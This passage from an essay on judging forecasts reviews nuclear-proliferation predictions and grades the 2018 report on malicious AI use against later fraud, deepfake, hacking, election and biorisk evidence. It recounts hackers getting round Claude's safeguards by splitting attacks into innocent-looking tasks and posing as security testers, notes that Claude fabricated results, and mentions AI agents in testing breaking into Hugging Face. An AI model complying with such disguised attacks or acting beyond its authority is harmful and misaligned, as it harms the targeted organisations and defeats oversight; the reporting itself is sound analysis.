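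Later accounts often change what Kennedy said. Yusuf (2009) writes in *Predicting Proliferation*, a review of nuclear forecasts for the Brookings Institution, that Kennedy predicted 15 to 25 new nuclear states. Kennedy's figures were totals that included the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. He also made the forecast conditional on the test-ban talks failing, and gave no probability.

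The world had six nuclear states at the end of 1970, counting Israel, which has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons. In 1975 it had at most seven, less than half of Kennedy's lower figure. His condition was only partly met, because the treaty that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed in August 1963 still allowed underground tests.

### What the intelligence agencies expected

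American agencies had been studying the question in secret since 1957. The National Security Archive, a research group that gets government documents declassified, published many of their reports in *National Intelligence Estimates of the Nuclear Proliferation Problem* (2005). In the first, analysts thought that up to ten more countries could make a few weapons, and they were nearly certain that the number of nuclear states would grow over the next decade. Yusuf adds that they thought Canada, France and Sweden could each make a few weapons within ten years without help. They judged that China and Israel would need major foreign assistance to get even one bomb in that time. Both got it, China from the Soviet Union and Israel from France, and had weapons by about 1967.

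In 1960 the analysts estimated that building nuclear weapons would take West Germany six to eight years, Sweden seven or eight, and a joint European project three to six. They thought none of the three was likely to go ahead unless circumstances changed.

*Predicting Nuclear Proliferation* (Lavoy, 2004) reports that Kennedy's warning drew on a memo his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had sent him a month earlier. McNamara named eight countries that might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, West Germany and Israel. Together with the four existing nuclear powers, that would make 12, fewer than the 15 or 20 Kennedy warned of by 1975. But McNamara had also warned that many more countries might follow as the cost of a bomb fell.

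In June 1963, three months after Kennedy's public forecast, the agencies made a much more accurate one, which stayed secret for decades. They agreed that eight countries besides France could afford a working nuclear force within ten years, but concluded that there would be no "widespread proliferation" in that time.

### How many countries built the bomb

| Date | Change | Nuclear-armed states |
| --- | --- | --- |
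| 1945 | United States | 1 |
| 1949 | Soviet Union | 2 |
| 1952 | Britain | 3 |
| 1960 | France | 4 |
| 1964 | China | 5 |
| About 1967 | Israel | 6 |
| 1974 | India tests a device | 7 |
| About 1980 | South Africa | 8 |
| Late 1980s | Pakistan | 9 |
| About 1990 | South Africa dismantles its weapons | 8 |
| 2006 | North Korea tests a device | 9 |
| 2026 | No further change | 9 |

Some of these dates depend on definitions. India called its 1974 test a peaceful explosion and declared itself a nuclear-weapon state only in 1998. The table leaves out Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which had Soviet warheads on their territory when the Soviet Union broke up but never had full control of them. The three countries had sent all the warheads to Russia by the end of 1996.

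South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. It began a crash programme in 1973, made six bombs that aircraft could carry, and ended the programme in 1989. By then it had withdrawn its troops from the war in Angola, and its government was preparing to negotiate an end to apartheid.

Many more countries stopped before they had a weapon. Sweden ran secret weapons research in the 1950s and 1960s. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, asked the Soviet Union and China for bombs, and both refused. Taiwan and South Korea began programmes and abandoned them under American pressure. Argentina and Brazil gave up work that could have led to a bomb, and Libya surrendered its equipment after 2003. A count of nuclear states does not show these reversals, and forecasters who expected the number only to rise made little allowance for them.

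### Right countries, wrong pace

Yusuf reviewed six decades of forecasts in declassified American documents and English-language books and articles. He found that the forecasts were persistently pessimistic, and that independent experts were more pessimistic than the intelligence agencies. If every country that forecasters had ever ranked among the top suspects had built nuclear weapons, there would have been at least 19 nuclear powers by 2009.

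He also found that every country that went nuclear had been on somebody's list beforehand. A long enough list will always include the right names, so this is weak evidence of skill at forecasting. In 1966 the British writer Leonard Beaton thought the world might have 32 nuclear states by 1995. McNamara's shorter list is a better test. Of his eight countries, two (China and Israel) had the bomb by his date of 1973, and two more (India and South Africa) got it later. He left out Pakistan and North Korea, which also built the bomb later.

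The agencies also got the dates of tests wrong, in both directions. In 1948 they thought the first Soviet test would most likely come in mid-1953, and they repeated this in a report five days before the test in August 1949. In 1957 they expected a Chinese test after 1967, but it came in 1964. In 1963 they predicted that India would test in 1967 or 1968, six or seven years too early.

Forecasters often reacted to the latest shock. In 1966 the agencies thought only India was likely to start building a bomb in the next several years. A year after India's 1974 test, the CIA listed ten more countries with both the potential and the incentive: Taiwan, South Korea, Pakistan, Argentina, Brazil, Libya, South Africa, Iran, Egypt and Spain. The test provided much less information about these countries than about India, and only Pakistan and South Africa went on to build a bomb.

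In 2009, Yusuf forecast that the nuclear world of 2020 might look much like the existing one. He was right about the number of nuclear states, which was nine in both years. Predicting "no change" is a good baseline for something that happens about once a decade, just as "not this year" is for household robots, but it misses the exceptions. Analysts still look for these, and CNAS (2026), a Washington research institute, examined South Korea, Saudi Arabia and Turkey as potential nuclear states. The CIA had listed South Korea in 1975, and Beaton had listed Turkey in 1966.

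### Capability and choice

In 1960 the British politician Denis Healey wrote that no country had yet resisted making nuclear weapons once it was physically able to. Canada was arguably already an exception, since Beaton and the journalist John Maddox later judged that it could have built a bomb from 1957. If Healey's rule had held, forecasters would have needed only to estimate when each country would be technically able to build a bomb.

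McNamara's memo shows why that was not enough. He estimated how many years each country was from a first test and also rated how much its government wanted the bomb. These are some of the rows Lavoy reproduces, with the outcomes added.

| Country | Years to first test, from 1963 | Motivation | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China | 0–1 | High | Tested in 1964 |
| Canada | 1–2 | Very low | Never built one |
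| Israel | 2–3 | Moderate to high | Had weapons by about 1967 |
| Sweden | 2–3 | Unclear | Ended its research |
| West Germany | 4–5 | Moderate | Never built one |
| India | 4–5 | Low, but depends on China | Tested in 1974 |
| Japan | 5–6 | Very low, but depends on China | Never built one |
| Egypt | Over 10 | Moderate to high | Gave up |

The motivation ratings were a better guide than the years. Someone who looked only at the years would have expected Canada to get the bomb before Israel, and Sweden to get it at about the same time as Israel. China and Israel had both the ability and a strong motive, and both built weapons. Egypt had the motive but not the ability.

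But motivation was also harder to predict. McNamara thought India's and Japan's decisions would depend on China. After China's nuclear test in 1964, India moved towards a bomb and Japan did not. Beaton and Maddox, among the few optimists, expected India, Israel, Sweden and Canada to keep abstaining, but were right only about Sweden and Canada.

A forecast of how many countries will build the bomb needs both probabilities. Suppose ten countries each have a 90% chance of being able to build one within ten years, and a country that is able has a 10% chance of deciding to. The expected number of new nuclear states is

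10 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.9

A forecaster who leaves out the decision gets nine, ten times too many, even though his engineering estimate is perfect.

India first tested a nuclear device in 1974, later than the predicted date of 1967 or 1968. Lavoy says that India could have made a nuclear explosive a few years before 1974 if its government had ordered a crash programme. The prediction was therefore closer to when India could have tested than to when Prime Minister Indira Gandhi chose to.

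### Why so many countries abstained

The most common explanation is that the United States promised to defend its allies, so they didn't need bombs of their own. The agencies argued in 1960 that this promise would restrain European countries as long as they believed it. The explanation fits West Germany, Italy, Japan, Canada and Australia, but not Britain and France, which were American allies and built weapons anyway, or Sweden and Switzerland, which were neutral and built none. Sweden may still have expected American help in a war, though. In South Korea and Taiwan, American protection worked partly because Washington could threaten to withdraw it if they pursued weapons.

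Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, most countries have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections. Six countries got the bomb in the 25 years before the treaty and four in the 56 years since, so the pace fell from about one every four years to one every 14. The treaty probably helped, but the countries that most wanted the bomb may have got it first. Governments also chose whether to join, which makes the treaty's effect harder to judge. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, while Sweden signed when it was already losing interest in the bomb. North Korea joined, then left in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

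Controls on exports of nuclear equipment can't explain why Germany, Japan and Canada didn't build nuclear weapons, since all three could make the equipment themselves. The controls mattered more for poorer countries, though they had large gaps. Pakistan got designs and materials abroad, and the network run by its engineer A. Q. Khan later sold equipment to Libya. Libya still had no bomb when it gave the equipment up. *China May Have Helped Pakistan Nuclear Weapons Design, Newly Declassified Intelligence Indicates* (Burr, 2013) cites a report, written before those sales, in which American intelligence analysts judged Libya highly unlikely to be able to build a bomb within ten years, partly because of poor leadership and a lack of coherent planning.

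Cost does little to explain why more countries didn't build nuclear weapons. In 1963 the agencies estimated that a country could set itself up to make two simple bombs a year for $140 million to $180 million, or up to about $1.9 billion in today's money. Missiles and bombers would have cost much more, but any large industrial country could have afforded them, and North Korea later built nuclear weapons while very poor.

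Domestic politics fits several cases that the other explanations miss. Public opposition to the bomb grew in Sweden while its military was still interested. The National Security Archive's *Declassified 1964 National Intelligence Estimate Predicts India's Bomb But Not Israel's* describes a 1964 estimate in which analysts thought a Japanese bomb unlikely, partly because of opposition at home. For West Germany they cited public opinion along with inspections and agreements with allies. Argentina and Brazil opened their nuclear sites to each other's inspectors after civilians replaced their military governments. But "domestic politics" can explain almost any decision afterwards, so it helps forecasters only if they can say beforehand which side will win.

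No single explanation covers every country. Alliances with the United States are probably the most common reason that industrial countries on the early lists did not build nuclear weapons, so it is hard to assume that those countries would keep abstaining if they stopped trusting Washington.

### Did the warnings prevent what they predicted?

Kennedy wanted his audience to support a test ban, so he hoped his forecast would be self-defeating. As with the year-2000 repairs, the outcome alone can't show whether the forecast defeated itself.

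When few countries build nuclear weapons after a warning, the warning may have worked, or the risk may have been low all along. If ten countries each have a 40% chance of building the bomb if nobody acts, four will build it on average. If governments respond to a warning and the chance falls to 10%, the average falls to one. The average would also be one if the chance had been 10% all along and the response did nothing, but the people who gave the warning could still claim to have prevented three countries from building the bomb.

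One way to tell these apart is to look at forecasts made before anyone acted. The June 1963 estimate, issued more than a month before the test-ban treaty, predicted that proliferation would not be widespread. McNamara had already rated Canada's and Japan's motivation as very low and Italy's as low, so these countries were unlikely to build the bomb even before the president raised the alarm. However, the analysts took existing American alliances for granted, and those alliances were partly a form of prevention.

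Another check is whether the response was strong enough to have had the claimed effect. Lavoy describes three American efforts that followed the growing alarm of 1963. The test ban was only partial, and a committee of intelligence analysts doubted that the cost of testing underground would deter anyone, though the CIA thought the ban might still discourage some countries politically. A proposed nuclear force shared among NATO allies was never created. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites but decided against it, and China tested its bomb in 1964. The Non-Proliferation Treaty was barely in force by the end of 1970. These measures seem too weak to explain why the world had six nuclear states that year instead of ten, so Kennedy's forecast for 1970 was probably exaggerated.

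The case that prevention worked is stronger for later decades, because there are records of particular governments changing course under pressure. These records are much better evidence than a low total of nuclear-armed countries. South Korea and Taiwan, for example, had started work on a bomb and stopped after the United States threatened them.

Comparing countries that came under pressure with countries that didn't can mislead us about whether pressure worked, because Washington put the most pressure on the governments it thought most likely to build a bomb. If half of those governments built one anyway, compared with a tenth of the others, the pressure could look harmful even if it had halved the number of new nuclear states.

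People's assumptions also distort their forecasts and their judgment of past ones. Pelopidas (2011), in *Oracles of Proliferation*, argues that American experts and policy-makers have long shared one view of nuclear history, which shapes how they see the past and the future. Someone who assumes that countries naturally want the bomb will count each country without it as a success for prevention, while someone who assumes that most never wanted it will see the same countries as evidence that the warnings were exaggerated.

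### Why 80 years without an attack prove little

The number of countries with nuclear weapons does not determine whether anyone will use them. More nuclear states mean more possible conflicts between them. Nine states make 36 pairs, and Kennedy's figure of 25 would have made 300, although most pairs have no reason to fight. But an attack could happen even if only two states had nuclear weapons.

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Yusuf thinks this record has so far vindicated the optimists. A simple way to turn it into an annual risk is the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the 18th century. If an event has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the estimated probability that it happens in the next one is

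(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

From 1946 to 2025 there were 80 full years with no attack, so *s* is 0, *n* is 80 and the estimate for the next year is 1/82, or about 1.2%. If the rule is right, there is a 38% chance of at least one nuclear attack in the next 50 years.

The 1.2% estimate is very uncertain. Laplace's rule assumes that every probability from 0% to 100% was equally plausible before the first year. On that assumption, after 80 years without the event, there is a 90% chance that the true annual risk is between 0.06% and 3.6%. Another standard starting assumption, which gives more weight to very low and very high risks, halves the estimate to 0.6%. The rule also assumes that the risk is the same every year, though 1962 was surely more dangerous than 1995.

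Eighty years without an attack are weak evidence about the annual risk. If the risk had been 0.1% a year, the chance of getting through those years without an attack would have been 92%. If it had been 1%, the chance would still have been 45%. This record therefore favours the lower figure by only about two to one, and someone who had good reasons to believe the higher one needn't change their mind. The RAND panel's forecasts of major war had the same problem.

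Near misses provide more information. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly decided that it was a false alarm. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, by one crew member's account, the captain of a Soviet submarine wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo at American ships and was talked out of it. Heisbourg argues in *How Bad Would the Further Spread of Nuclear Weapons Be* that the long absence of nuclear attacks has made people too relaxed about how past proliferation turned out.

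But near misses can be used to estimate the annual risk only if we know how likely each one was to end in an attack. Suppose there were ten in 80 years. If each had a 5% chance, the average risk was about 0.6% a year, and the chance of escaping all ten was 60%. If each had a 20% chance, the risk was 2.5% a year and the chance of escaping all ten was 11%. Historians can't measure these chances, and they disagree about what a false alarm shows. When an officer correctly ignores one, that can be evidence of luck or of a system with a sensible person in the right place. Still, the more such incidents turn up in the archives, the harder it is to believe that the annual risk is as low as 0.06%.

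## The 2018 report on malicious use of AI and what followed

Forecasters of AI misuse have less evidence to work with than forecasters of nuclear proliferation, who had to predict the choices of a few dozen governments and whose subject included tests that are hard to hide. Millions of people can get AI, and those who misuse it usually conceal the fact. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, by Brundage, Avin and colleagues, is the best-known forecast of AI misuse, and it came out in February 2018, long enough ago to check. It described how criminals, terrorists and governments might soon turn AI against people's computers, physical safety and politics.

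### How the report was made

The report had 26 authors, from universities, research institutes, OpenAI and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. It grew out of a two-day workshop in Oxford in February 2017 with 36 listed participants, including specialists in AI, computer security and drones. On the first day, they split into groups to discuss threats and then defences. On the second, a smaller group voted on which defences seemed useful and practical. The participants published no vote on how likely each threat was, and the report gives almost no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for it.

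Brundage and colleagues wrote that their scenarios were not definitive forecasts and that some might never happen. But they also wrote "we expect" about many developments, and it is fair to grade those predictions. They were describing what would happen if people failed to develop adequate defences and, like Kennedy, they hoped that their warning would keep this from happening.

The 2018 report covered only AI that researchers had already demonstrated or that seemed plausible within five years, that is, by February 2023. This limit applied to the technology and not to the crimes, so the report is closer to a forecast of when capabilities would exist than of when they would be deployed.

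The 2018 report defined malicious use loosely, as any practice intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. This definition excludes accidents and indirect effects such as mass unemployment. It also excludes some alarming events of 2026, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by AI agents that OpenAI was testing, because no person had intended it.

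### Three expected changes

Brundage and colleagues expected AI to expand existing threats, create new ones and change the typical attack. Existing threats would grow because cheap software can replace skilled labour, so more people could carry out attacks, and do so more often. New threats would come from abilities that people lack, such as imitating a stranger's voice exactly, and from weaknesses in AI systems. The typical attack would become more effective, more finely targeted, harder to trace and more likely to exploit flaws in AI.

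Their main example was spear phishing, in which a criminal researches a victim and writes a message that seems to come from a friend or colleague. Ordinary phishing sends the same message to everyone. Let *p* be the chance that a message works, *v* the amount the criminal gets if it does and *c* the cost of sending it. The expected profit per message is

*pv* − *c*

so a message is worth sending only if *v* is greater than *c*/*p*. Suppose a tailored message takes $20 of someone's time and works once in 100 tries. The criminal then needs victims who will lose more than $2,000. If AI cuts the cost to 10 cents and the message works equally well, anyone who might lose more than $10 becomes worth attacking. These numbers are invented, but they show how AI could greatly increase the number of victims without making any single message more convincing.

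### Possible, effective and observed

Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, separate the evidence about misuse into three stages, which they call plausibility, performance and observed use.

Plausibility is whether a system can do the harmful thing even once. Companies usually test this by red-teaming, which means asking people to try to misuse the system as an adversary would. They can do this before releasing a product, but a failure to get the harmful result proves little. Goldstein and Sastry mention a study in which adding "Take a deep breath" to a request improved a model's performance, so a tester who fails may not have found the right words.

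Performance is how well the system does a harmful task compared with existing methods, including people doing it themselves. Researchers measure this with standard tests and experiments. Observed use is whether people actually use the system for harm. Researchers learn this from AI companies' monitoring, journalists and other investigators, and incident databases, all of which miss people who successfully hide what they do.

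Researchers had demonstrated automated spear phishing before the 2018 report came out. In 2016, a team at the security company ZeroFox built a system that wrote tweets tailored to each target's interests, and many targets clicked the links in them.

In 2024 Fred Heiding and colleagues sent phishing emails to 101 volunteers. A language model researched some of the volunteers online and wrote to them with no human help, and 54% of them clicked the link. The click rate was also 54% for emails written by human experts, and 12% for a generic phishing email. The sample was small, and volunteers may be less careful than employees. But the result fits the 2018 argument, because the model matched the experts at a much lower cost.

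Actual malicious use of AI is also well established. Microsoft and OpenAI reported in February 2024 that hackers linked to several governments had used language models for tasks that included drafting phishing messages. It is much harder to find out how common such use is. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which compiles complaints from victims of internet crime, lists 191,561 complaints about phishing and related deception, of which only 803 (0.4%) mention AI. Readers can't tell from a well-written email whether AI wrote it, so this figure is closer to the share of people who suspected AI than to the share of messages that AI wrote.

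### Eight claims graded

For eight claims from the 2018 report, the table adds whether the misuse became common and how much damage it did, since the three stages cover neither. Dollar figures are losses that Americans reported for 2025, unless otherwise noted.

| Claim | Possible | Observed | Common by 2026 | Measured damage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tailored phishing written by AI | 2016 | Yes | Probably | $10 million in phishing complaints that mention AI |
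| Chatbots that win a victim's trust in long conversations | About 2022 | Yes | Apparently, in investment scams | Part of $632 million |
| Fraud with cloned voices | About 2017 | 2019 | Unclear | Over $5 million in fake emergency calls |
| Impersonation on video calls | About 2022 | 2022 | Unclear | About $25 million in one case in Hong Kong |
| Hacking largely automated by AI | 2025 | 2025 | Unclear | No reliable total |
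| Fake recordings of politicians | About 2017 | 2022 | Yes, around elections | No measured effect on a result |
| Mass propaganda tailored to each person | About 2023 | Mass production yes, tailoring rarely | Unclear | No measured effect on a result |
| Dismissing real evidence as fake | Needs no AI | Yes | Unclear | Some effect in survey experiments |

The technology described in most of these claims arrived within the five years. The main exception was automated hacking, which arrived about two and a half years late. The recorded damage is much more uneven. Fraud accounts for most of the measured financial losses, while the measured effect on politics has been very small.

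### What the fraud figures can show

The FBI received 22,364 complaints in 2025 that mentioned AI, 2.2% of all complaints. They involved losses of $893 million, about 4% of the $20.9 billion total. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the $893 million. According to the FBI, criminals use AI to hold thousands of conversations that seem different to each victim, and to make videos in which celebrities or chief executives appear to endorse an investment. The conversations are close to what the 2018 report predicted, which was that chatbots would gain people's trust through longer dialogues.

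The $893 million could be too low or too high as a measure of the damage AI did. It is too low if many victims never realised that AI was involved. The FBI argues that this must be so because investment scams as a whole cost more than $8 billion, but the gap between $632 million and $8 billion would be the same if most of these scams used no AI. The figure is too high if the criminals would have got the money anyway. A man who loses $100,000 to a scammer with an AI-generated profile photo adds the full $100,000 to the total, though a stolen photo might have worked as well.

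The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, estimates that online crime cost Americans $148 billion in 2025, including $6.3 billion from fraud that used AI, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes in 2025* (2026). Both figures are about 7.1 times the FBI's. The group appears to have multiplied every category by the same factor to account for unreported crime, so its AI figure contains no separate evidence about AI.

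The FBI's numbers give only weak support to the expectation of Brundage and colleagues that attacks with AI would be more effective. The average loss in an investment complaint that mentioned AI was about $145,000, compared with $118,000 for all investment complaints. When criminals posed as executives or suppliers to trick a business into paying them, the average was $224,000 with AI and $123,000 overall. But the average loss was lower with AI for romance scams ($30,000 against $40,000) and for fake technical support. The higher averages may also arise partly because people who lose more investigate more thoroughly and so are more likely to discover that AI was involved.

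### Voices and faces

In 2017 a startup called Lyrebird was selling software that imitated people's voices. Brundage and colleagues saw no obvious reason why the imitations could not become perfect. In 2019 criminals phoned the head of a British energy company, apparently using a cloned version of his German boss's voice, and got him to transfer €220,000.

Criminals also use cloned voices in calls to families, in which a grandchild seems to beg for money after an accident or arrest. These calls have been widely publicized, but Americans reported only a little over $5 million in losses to them in 2025. Many victims are probably too embarrassed to report the calls. Investigators usually have no recording, so they often can't tell whether the voice was cloned or someone imitated the grandchild over a poor connection.

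The report was more cautious about video, saying that chatbots might "perhaps eventually" pass as another person in a video chat. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, joined a video call with what looked like the chief financial officer and several colleagues. All of them were fake, and he sent the criminals about $25 million. That loss was nearly as large as the $30 million that American businesses reported losing to AI-assisted impersonation of executives and suppliers in 2025. One more or one fewer fraud of this size can greatly change a yearly total.

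Some impersonators want access more than money. The FBI describes applicants for remote jobs whose lips do not quite match their voices, and says they generally seem to want to get into private computer networks. Dollar losses measure this threat poorly because the harm comes later and may be recorded under a different category.

The 2018 report touched only briefly on the most common harmful use of fake video, which was putting other people's faces into pornography. People had begun using AI to do this in late 2017. Brundage and colleagues treated it mainly as an early sign that people would stop trusting video, and they expected the technology's most important effects to be political. In 2019 the security company Deeptrace counted 14,678 fake videos online and found that 96% were pornographic, made without the consent of the women in them.

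### AI-assisted hacking

Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI when they published their report in 2018. They cited a 2017 survey at Black Hat, a security conference, in which 62% of respondents expected attackers to use AI within 12 months. That prediction was either too early or impossible to check, since victims rarely see the attacker's tools.

Anthropic has reported the clearest cases, in which attackers used its Claude models. In August 2025 it said that one criminal had used Claude to break into and extort at least 17 organisations, with some demands above $500,000. In November it described a spying campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and got into a few of them.

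Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80% to 90% of the work in the campaign. The hackers chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. They got round Claude's safeguards by splitting the work into innocent-looking tasks and pretending to be a security firm testing its clients' defences. Claude sometimes made things up, reporting passwords that did not work or "secret" documents that were already public, so the hackers had to check its results.

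This closely matches the report's claim that attackers would use AI, alone or alongside people, to choose targets and respond to what they found. However, outside security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too few technical details for them to confirm its account. Anthropic also benefits if people think its models are powerful and its monitoring works.

The case went against another 2018 forecast, that AI would make attacks harder to trace. The hackers used Anthropic's service, so the company could read what they had typed. An attacker who runs a freely available model on their own computer leaves no such record, so the forecast may still be right for such attackers. If so, the known cases will be misleading, because they will come mostly from services that keep records.

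In one of the report's fictional scenarios, criminals use AI to find software flaws and build a program called WannaLaugh, which infects hundreds of millions of devices and makes tens of millions of people pay €300 each to recover their data. That would cost victims billions of euros, and no known attack using AI has caused losses close to that. For 2025 the FBI lists only 16 complaints that mention both AI and ransomware (software that locks up a victim's data until they pay), with no reported losses. It warns that its ransomware figures are artificially low, partly because they usually leave out lost business and some victims report no amount.

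Brundage and colleagues also predicted that protecting people from manipulation would be much harder than protecting computers from hacking. The complaints so far fit that prediction, since nearly all the reported AI losses came from tricking people.

### The 2024 elections

More than 60 countries held national elections in 2024, the first big election year after good image, voice and text generators became widely available. Those elections were a reasonable test of the report's political forecasts, although they came a year after the five-year period it covered.

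Political fakes did appear. In March 2022 a crude video circulated of Ukraine's president telling his soldiers to surrender. In January 2024 thousands of voters in New Hampshire got a phone call that used a copy of President Biden's voice to tell them not to vote in the state's primary. Biden won the primary anyway, and American regulators fined the consultant behind the call $6 million.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton examined 78 cases of AI use in elections that the magazine *Wired* had collected. They judged that half were not meant to deceive. These included satire and campaigns' open use of AI for tasks such as translating a speech. Most of the deceptive ones could have been made cheaply without AI, by editing a real video or hiring an impersonator. Meta said that AI content was less than 1% of the election misinformation its fact-checkers rated in major elections that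 year, though fact-checkers see only a small part of what people post. Researchers at Britain's Alan Turing Institute found no evidence that AI fakes had measurably changed a result.

These studies can't rule out small effects. A fake that moved half a percent of voters could decide a close election, but a poll of 1,000 people could miss that shift because its margin of error is about three percentage points. The studies are still good evidence against the idea that AI would overwhelm elections in 2024.

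Brundage and colleagues expected propaganda to work better once AI could tailor it to each person. Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts tested this with GPT-4 in an experiment on more than 8,000 people. The model's political messages were persuasive, but those tailored to the reader's age, politics and other traits were no more persuasive on average than the untailored ones. This weakens the argument that tailoring makes propaganda more effective, although newer models might tailor messages more skilfully. In October 2024, OpenAI reported that it had disrupted more than 20 deceptive or hacking operations that year. Operators could produce posts very cheaply, but OpenAI said that none of the election-related operations had built a lasting audience.

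The report predicted that good forgeries would make it easier for politicians to deny real evidence. In August 2024 Donald Trump falsely claimed that a photograph of a crowd at Kamala Harris's rally was AI-generated. In experiments with more than 15,000 Americans, Kaylyn Schiff and colleagues found that politicians could win back some support by calling a true scandal misinformation if people had read about it, but generally not if they had seen it on video. Video was apparently still persuasive at the time of the experiments. If people come to trust it less, false denials of video evidence might start to work too.

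### The forecast and the trial on biological risk

Fraud is common enough to measure, but officials worry most about rare disasters, such as someone using AI to help cause an epidemic. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, December 2024) reviewed the research on this risk and found it to be at an early stage and often speculative.

In a study published in July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year. The institute then asked what the risk would be if a language model could match a top team of virologists on a written test about solving laboratory problems. The median expert's estimate rose to 1.5%. With safeguards on the models and mandatory checks on orders of synthetic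 genetic material, it fell back to 0.4%.

Most of the experts did not expect a model to match the virologists until after 2030. But when the institute ran the test with the research group SecureBio, OpenAI's o3 model, released in April 2025, already matched them. The forecast was at least five years too late, another case of this institute's panels underestimating AI on written tests.

The annual risk is not necessarily 1.5% now. That rate would mean a 14% chance of such an epidemic over ten years, compared with 3% at the lower rate. People who expected the capability in the 2030s may have assumed it would come with other advances, such as better laboratory robots, and included those in their estimate. A model that passes the test in 2025 does so before those advances have happened. The experts might also have assumed that a model this good at answering questions would be equally good at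 helping a beginner do the work.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested that assumption in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One could use the internet without AI, and the other could also use the best language models of mid-2025, with the biology safety filters turned off. Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone, with goals but no instructions, on standard tasks that together model part of the process of producing a virus.

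Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Nine successes are too few to tell whether AI made a difference. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI greatly reducing the success rate or more than doubling it.

Other results suggest a modest benefit. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five individual tasks and got further through most of the steps. After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in one statistical model, which estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource. Over the weeks, participants with AI came to think it was helping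 them less, and those without it became more convinced that they were missing out.

By contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that language models let people with limited training perform at or above expert level on biology tasks done entirely at a computer. Together, the two studies suggest that AI had removed much of the difficulty of knowing what to do but less of the difficulty of doing it.

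The trial is reassuring about beginners using mid-2025 models, but it provides little evidence about trained biologists or later models. The forecast can't be tested soon because, as with nuclear attacks, ten years without incident would hardly help anyone choose between the two estimates of the risk.

### Counting incidents

The AI Incident Database collects cases in which an AI system allegedly harmed someone or nearly did. People often cite it as evidence that AI is causing more harm each year. It includes accidents, such as a driverless car hitting a cyclist, as well as deliberate misuse, so its total does not measure malicious use as the 2018 report defined it. A non-profit runs the database, and anyone can submit a case. Editors review the submissions, most of which are news stories, and group reports of the same event into a single incident.

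Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 incidents in the database for 2024, up 56% from 149 in 2023. The FBI's 22,364 complaints for the following year show that such a count captures only a small part of the problem. A single embarrassing chatbot reply and a fraud with thousands of victims can also each count as one incident.

The number of recorded incidents depends on how many events happen, how many of those somebody recognises as involving AI, and how many of the recognised ones reach the database. Suppose there are 10,000 events in a year, people recognise AI in 10% of them, and 5% of those get recorded. The database gains

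10,000 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 50

incidents. If people become more alert and the two shares rise to 15% and 6%, it gains 90 the next year, an increase of 80% with no more harm than before. The error can also go the other way. If events double to 20,000 but journalists get bored with stories about cloned voices and record only 2.5% of the recognised cases, the count stays at 50.

Official figures have the same problem. According to the FBI, phishing complaints from Americans over 60 rose 17-fold, from 2,856 in 2023 to 48,064 in 2025. Phishing complaints from people of all ages fell by about a third over the same two years, so most of the increase among older people probably comes from a change in how the FBI recorded complaints or complainants' ages. An FBI agent told the Baltimore television station WMAR-2 News, in *You're on a hit list*, that internet-crime losses had doubled in three years but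 that some of the rise "may be new reporting".

The FBI does not yet have the data to show a trend in crime involving AI. Its report for 2025 was the first in 25 years to include a section on AI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*, and the report's tables for older people show that the FBI did not record AI in 2023 or 2024.

A numerical forecast for 2030 depends on the assumed pattern of growth. If the number of incidents added to the AI Incident Database each year kept growing by 56% from 2024, it would reach about 3,400 in 2030. If it rose by 84 each year instead, it would reach about 740. Both calculations start from the same two numbers and assume that the editors keep the same standards, have time to process everything and get the same share of cases from the press. Neither allows for better defences, the condition Brundage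 and colleagues attached to their own forecast.

Even an accurate extrapolation can mislead readers about AI's role. In 2024 the consulting firm Deloitte forecast that generative AI could help push American fraud losses from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion in 2027. The 2023 figure is close to the FBI's total for all internet crime that year. Steady growth between Deloitte's two figures would give about $22 billion in 2025, and the FBI recorded $20.9 billion, so the forecast is nearly on course. But complaints that mention AI accounted for only about 4% of that recorded total. Losses could reach $40 billion in 2027 regardless of how much of the growth AI caused.

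## Armed drones and autonomous weapons

Armed drones are the only flying, walking or rolling robots that have killed people in large numbers. Forecasts about them have to predict what the drones will do on their own and who will use them against whom.

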